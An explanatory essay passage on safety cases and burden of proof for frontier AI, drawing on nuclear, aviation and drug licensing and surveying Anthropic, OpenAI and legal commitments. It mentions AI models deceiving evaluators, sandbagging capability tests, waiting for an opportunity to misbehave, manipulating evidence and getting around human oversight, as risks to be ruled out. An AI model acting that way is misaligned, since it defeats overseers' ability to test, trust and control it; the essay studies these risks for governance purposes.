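The developer's evidence would cover the model's behavior, inner workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. One suggested test is whether a developer's tools can distinguish deceptive models from honest ones when both give the same answers. According to the paper, however, research on the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

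### Whether the comparison holds

Engineers understand the physics of reactors and aircraft, can measure how often parts fail, and can define the conditions under which the machines will operate. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Its developer cannot list everything that users will ask it to do, and some users will try to get around its safeguards. Nuclear risk assessment has trouble with deliberate harm too. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety named sabotage as one reason nobody could show with great confidence that a large fuel melt was much rarer than once in 10,000 reactor-years. But deliberate harm is central to the AI case, since the main worry about biological weapons is that someone will use a model to help make one.

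Past experience with AI is also a poor substitute for measured failure rates. The NRC warns against estimating a plant's risk from the accident record of all plants, because designs differ and safety has improved over time. This problem is worse for AI models, whose abilities can change greatly within months.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that risk estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very wide range instead of a clear cutoff. They still recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, and an affirmative safety approach to enforcing them. *Affirmative safety* also treats poor understanding as a source of risk. It quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing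 a disaster. Feynman saw the erosion as a warning that the equipment was not working as expected, and thought the earlier successes did not guarantee the next.

This is a good reason to count an inconclusive result against the developer, but it does not make a numerical threshold workable. If informed estimates of a model's risk run from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, a limit of 1 in 100,000 falls inside that range, and the decision depends on whose estimate the regulator believes.

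Drug approval is a partial precedent for AI, because regulators approve some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. The manufacturer shows safety through trials that expose more people at each stage. Similar trials could work for many everyday harms of AI, but nobody can run a trial to find out how often a model contributes to a pandemic.

The history of nuclear licensing is more useful to the critics. The US regulator licensed reactors for years before a method for calculating their overall risk first became available in October 1975. Until then, applicants had to make their case for safety without such a calculation. They analysed certain hypothetical accidents under pessimistic assumptions, to put an upper limit on the consequences, and relied on defence in depth. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to assume that a model has every dangerous ability they cannot rule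 out, and then to show that their safeguards would still hold. This history also weakens Campos's claim that a developer cannot make a case for safety without a figure for acceptable risk.

A serious weakness of the early method was that it depended on choosing the right accidents to analyse. The 1975 study found that small pipe breaks could matter more than the large break that plants were designed to survive. Four years later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, coolant escaped through a stuck valve and part of the core melted. The containment largely held, so defence in depth worked even though the analysis had neglected this kind of accident. A worst case is harder to find for AI. The amount of radioactive material in a core limits what a reactor can release, but nobody knows of a similar limit on the harm a very capable model could do, especially if someone steals and copies its weights.

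### When the paperwork is in order

A developer can meet the burden of proof with a safety analysis that turns out to be wrong. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but it rated this as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem, so the strictest requirements did not apply. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and key officials did not know how powerful Boeing had made the final version of MCAS.

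The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument that it was acceptably safe. In September 2006, a year after the contractor BAE Systems finished the document, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review in 2009, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

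An AI developer could make either mistake, by assuming that staff would notice and stop a misbehaving model, or by treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof that its methods work. Placing the burden of proof on the developer prevents these mistakes only if the reviewer can challenge the developer's assumptions.

### What strict licensing costs

Delay can cause deaths when the alternative is also dangerous. In 1980 the NRC's advisers cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. They proposed a goal of fewer than two cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity. A large reactor produces nearly that much in a year, so if a one-year delay meant burning coal instead, the pollution would kill roughly 9 to 175 people by the coal estimate, or fewer with a cleaner substitute.

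It is much less clear how much delay the licensing system has caused. In his executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump notes that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, while only two authorized since then had entered commercial operation. He blames the NRC for trying to protect Americans from remote risks without regard to the cost. But the order is an argument for reform and does not separate the effect of licensing from other causes, such as construction overruns, slower growth in electricity demand and cheap natural gas.

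The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. The agency has also proposed dropping a 50-year-old principle of minimizing people's exposure to radiation, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). These changes make licensing faster and may lower the standard, but the burden of proof stays with the applicant. A rule from October 2026 lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still demonstrate compliance and identify any differences that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

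Even this faster 18-month review could end long after an AI model was obsolete, given the pace of recent releases. Aviation avoids some of this delay because one type certificate covers thousands of aircraft built to the same design. An AI regulator could try to approve a developer's safeguards for a whole family of models, but the developer would then have to show that those safeguards still worked for models more capable than any it had tested.

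## Safety cases for AI, and how far companies have accepted the burden

If an AI developer has to show that its system is safe, the usual proposal is that it present its evidence in a safety case, the kind of document that BAE Systems got badly wrong for the Nimrod. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into an objective, a scope, an argument and evidence. They presume that a system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe, which is the default that critics of RSPs want.

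Their sketch for an imaginary model shows what goes into each part. The objective is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope is the setting in which the case holds, where anyone with a free account can use the model and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff. The scope also allows for a year of expected improvements in tools and prompts, after which the developer has to write a new case. The evidence includes test results, consultations with experts and reports from outside teams that tried to get the model to do harm. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to show that the model meets the objective.

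An RSP covers everything a company builds, while a safety case covers one system. In its safety case, a developer can reuse the capability thresholds from its RSP, but it has to explain why a model below them is safe enough. That would mean answering Campos's question about why ARC Evals set its limit at "most" people with a life sciences degree.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, and expected developers to rely on them in roughly this order as models became more capable:

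- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.
- **Control:** the model might be able to cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted it, but measures such as monitoring prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers judge the system to be safe, and the developer has shown that these advisers are honest and at least as reliable as human decision-makers.

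Trustworthiness is hard to establish because a model could behave well in every test and then go badly wrong on a rare input nobody tried, or wait for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example safety arguments on practicality, strength and usefulness for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. They thought strong arguments for such systems would probably need new research, so a demand for proof could still amount to a ban on those systems for some time.

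A real argument is likely to mix these kinds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about the danger from misaligned models. The first, partly an inability argument, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third, a trustworthiness argument, is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". The sixth is that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company also had its model Claude review the assessment, a small step towards deference. Campos's complaint about the word "unlikely" in the 2023 policy applies to these claims too, since readers could assign them very different probabilities.

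### A cyber argument, from top claim to test result

In 2024 Arthur Goemans and co-authors published a template for an inability argument about hacking. Its main claim is that the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides this into claims about particular ways of doing harm, links each claim to a test task, and links each task to a result. For example, one way of doing harm might be to break into well-defended company networks without human help. The test could be a simulated network such as Zero Energy, and the result could be that the model failed every time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

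To get from that result back up to the top claim, the developer needs several more claims. In the general form given by Clymer and colleagues, there are six:

1. Experts have identified the ways in which attackers, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe.
2. They have designed test tasks that a model would have to be able to do in order to carry out any of these attacks.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after training on examples of how to do them.
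4. This training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will remain incapable while it is in use, even as people modify it or give it new tools.
6. The experts are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to do harm.

The test result supports only the third claim, and a short run of failures supports it weakly. If a model fails 12 times out of 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because $(1-0.22)^{12}\approx 0.05$. A 22 percent success rate would not deter an attacker who can try repeatedly. The fourth claim was also open to doubt for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

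If reviewers are 95 percent sure of each of the six claims, given the others, they can be only about 74 percent sure that all six are true. The other 26 percent is the chance that the argument fails to rule out a catastrophe, not the chance that one happens, since a model with dangerous abilities may never do serious harm. To be 99.9 percent sure of the whole argument, they would have to be about 99.98 percent sure of each claim.

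An inability argument depends on the same capability evaluations as an RSP. If a model sandbags successfully, both fail. Moving the burden of proof does not itself improve the test, but it changes the decision when the test is weak. A reviewer of a safety case can reject a result that shows no dangerous ability because the developer has not shown that the test would have detected one. This gives the developer a reason to develop a better test.

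In October 2024, Anthropic accepted more of the burden of proof but made the standard less definite. According to its policy's change log, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the capability thresholds. It also dropped the requirement for a sixfold safety margin, because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

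### Two objections to safety cases

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) partly agree with this criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe has an incentive to look for supporting evidence and stop when the document is persuasive. That is close to what happened with the Nimrod. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

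Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development. A developer also has to decide eventually whether its evidence is good enough, and a written argument lets other people find mistakes in that decision. As a further protection against one-sided reasoning, Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers originally designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered the method and rejected it. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a written opposing case would fail to help. Greenblatt worries about people who argue for only one side, and assigning somebody to argue the other side addresses that worry more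 directly than giving up the written argument.

Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for AI tend to rest on the developer having found nothing wrong with the model at deployment. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and keep revising it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions its engineers made to prevent failures, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence. An AI developer could similarly train a model in a way that limits its knowledge of biological weapons, or consider before building a new type of model whether that model's reasoning would be harder to monitor.

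This criticism is fair to much of the early work, but not all of it. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment but said that developers could adapt their framework to training decisions, and Buhl and colleagues noted that in some settings the safety case begins before development. AI models are also harder to predict than engines. An engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will behave, but a developer that removes virology papers from its training data still has to test the model to find out what it knows. Good design decisions therefore cannot replace capability evaluations, but they can provide evidence that does not depend on test performance, which is valuable if the model might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing, also supports Feakins and colleagues.

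### What Anthropic accepts

In 2025, Anthropic's policy still included a promise, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, to develop an "affirmative case" about models with misaligned goals. In it, the company would identify the main risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Since version 3.0 of the policy, the equivalent demand has been among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

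In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that a developer "should make a strong argument" for safety at each of four capability thresholds. The lowest is the ability to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. At this threshold, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The highest is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. There the argument has to address attackers backed by the most powerful states, malicious insiders including the company's chief executive, and the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment.

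Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge these arguments. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must get an outside review if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block a model. The policy does not define "strong" numerically, and a developer that fails to make the argument does not automatically have to stop. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations on known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it says only that it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

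Anthropic says it has not bound itself because of competition. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Critics can answer that even if this argument shows that stopping would be worse, it doesn't show that going ahead is safe. Campos had already pointed out in 2023 that every company considers itself one of the careful ones. The argument also depends on how much a careful company influences the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and that two careless rivals would add 3 points each if it paused. Pausing then leaves a total risk of 6 points. If the careful developer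 continues, and its example and research reduce each rival's risk to 2.4 points, the total is 5.8, so pausing is slightly worse. If they reduce each rival's risk only to 2.8 points, the total is 6.6, and pausing is better.

Under the critics' rule, the developer would have to show that its influence was large enough. Anthropic accepts a little of this burden. If it believes the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by comparison with its competitors, it has to explain the comparison in its risk report. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

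Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those above the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
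- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

In both cases that require a delay, Anthropic may continue if the evidence is inconclusive. It must delay only when it is confident about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information it needs. A rival that keeps its progress and safeguards secret could prevent either commitment from applying. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to.

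Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that these commitments stopped being hypothetical on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the automated-research threshold. One way to meet the threshold is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic based its decision on its expectations for future models. It did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR had reviewed an unredacted version of the August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Outsiders cannot easily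 check the November decision, because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing the forecasts for future models.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. This shows that a company can hold back voluntarily, even in a competitive market. But a pause in general release would not prevent another incident like the one at OpenAI, which involved unreleased models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants it to slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

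### What OpenAI accepts

OpenAI's proposals place the burden earlier, during training. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for "structured safety documentation" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases a goal, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard because each new level of capability brings unpredictable behaviour.

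A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. The documentation has to cover how the training avoids encouraging bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

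These guidelines come close to the critics' rule, because the run cannot continue without an argument for safety and a single doubtful reviewer can stop it. The written dissent is a sensible response to Greenblatt's worry about one-sided reasoning. But the people who write, criticize and judge the case all work for OpenAI. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the case but have no veto. The guidelines as reported also set no maximum acceptable risk, so a reviewer who is 98 percent confident in a run has no rule for deciding whether to stop it. OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines when it published them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

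OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared industry standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes it as an attempt to get AI companies to agree on limits. One of its two principles calls for limits, which would change over time, on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Under the other, going beyond each new capability threshold should "require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", so the developer would carry the burden of proof at every threshold. But OpenAI gave no figure for "sufficient" and did not name anyone to judge the demonstration or enforce the result.

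In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) concluded that the proposal amounts to having no limits. This is too harsh about the burden of proof, since the principle would count missing evidence against the developer. It is a reasonable criticism of the standard of proof, because a company that decides for itself what is sufficient can choose any standard it likes. Downes notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity normally measures how well a language model predicts text, so it might help define a capability threshold, but it would not show whether the safeguards at that threshold work.

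### What the law requires

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, mostly requires disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. A developer does not have to convince the state that a model is safe before releasing it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the critics' rule. Companies that sign it commit to proceeding with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) to be acceptable, and to justifying that judgement to the EU's AI Office. But signing is voluntary, and the companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk and do not need the office's prior approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI,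 2026), explains how the company's practices align with both sets of rules. Under the framework, OpenAI's process for assessing and reducing risk applies to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.
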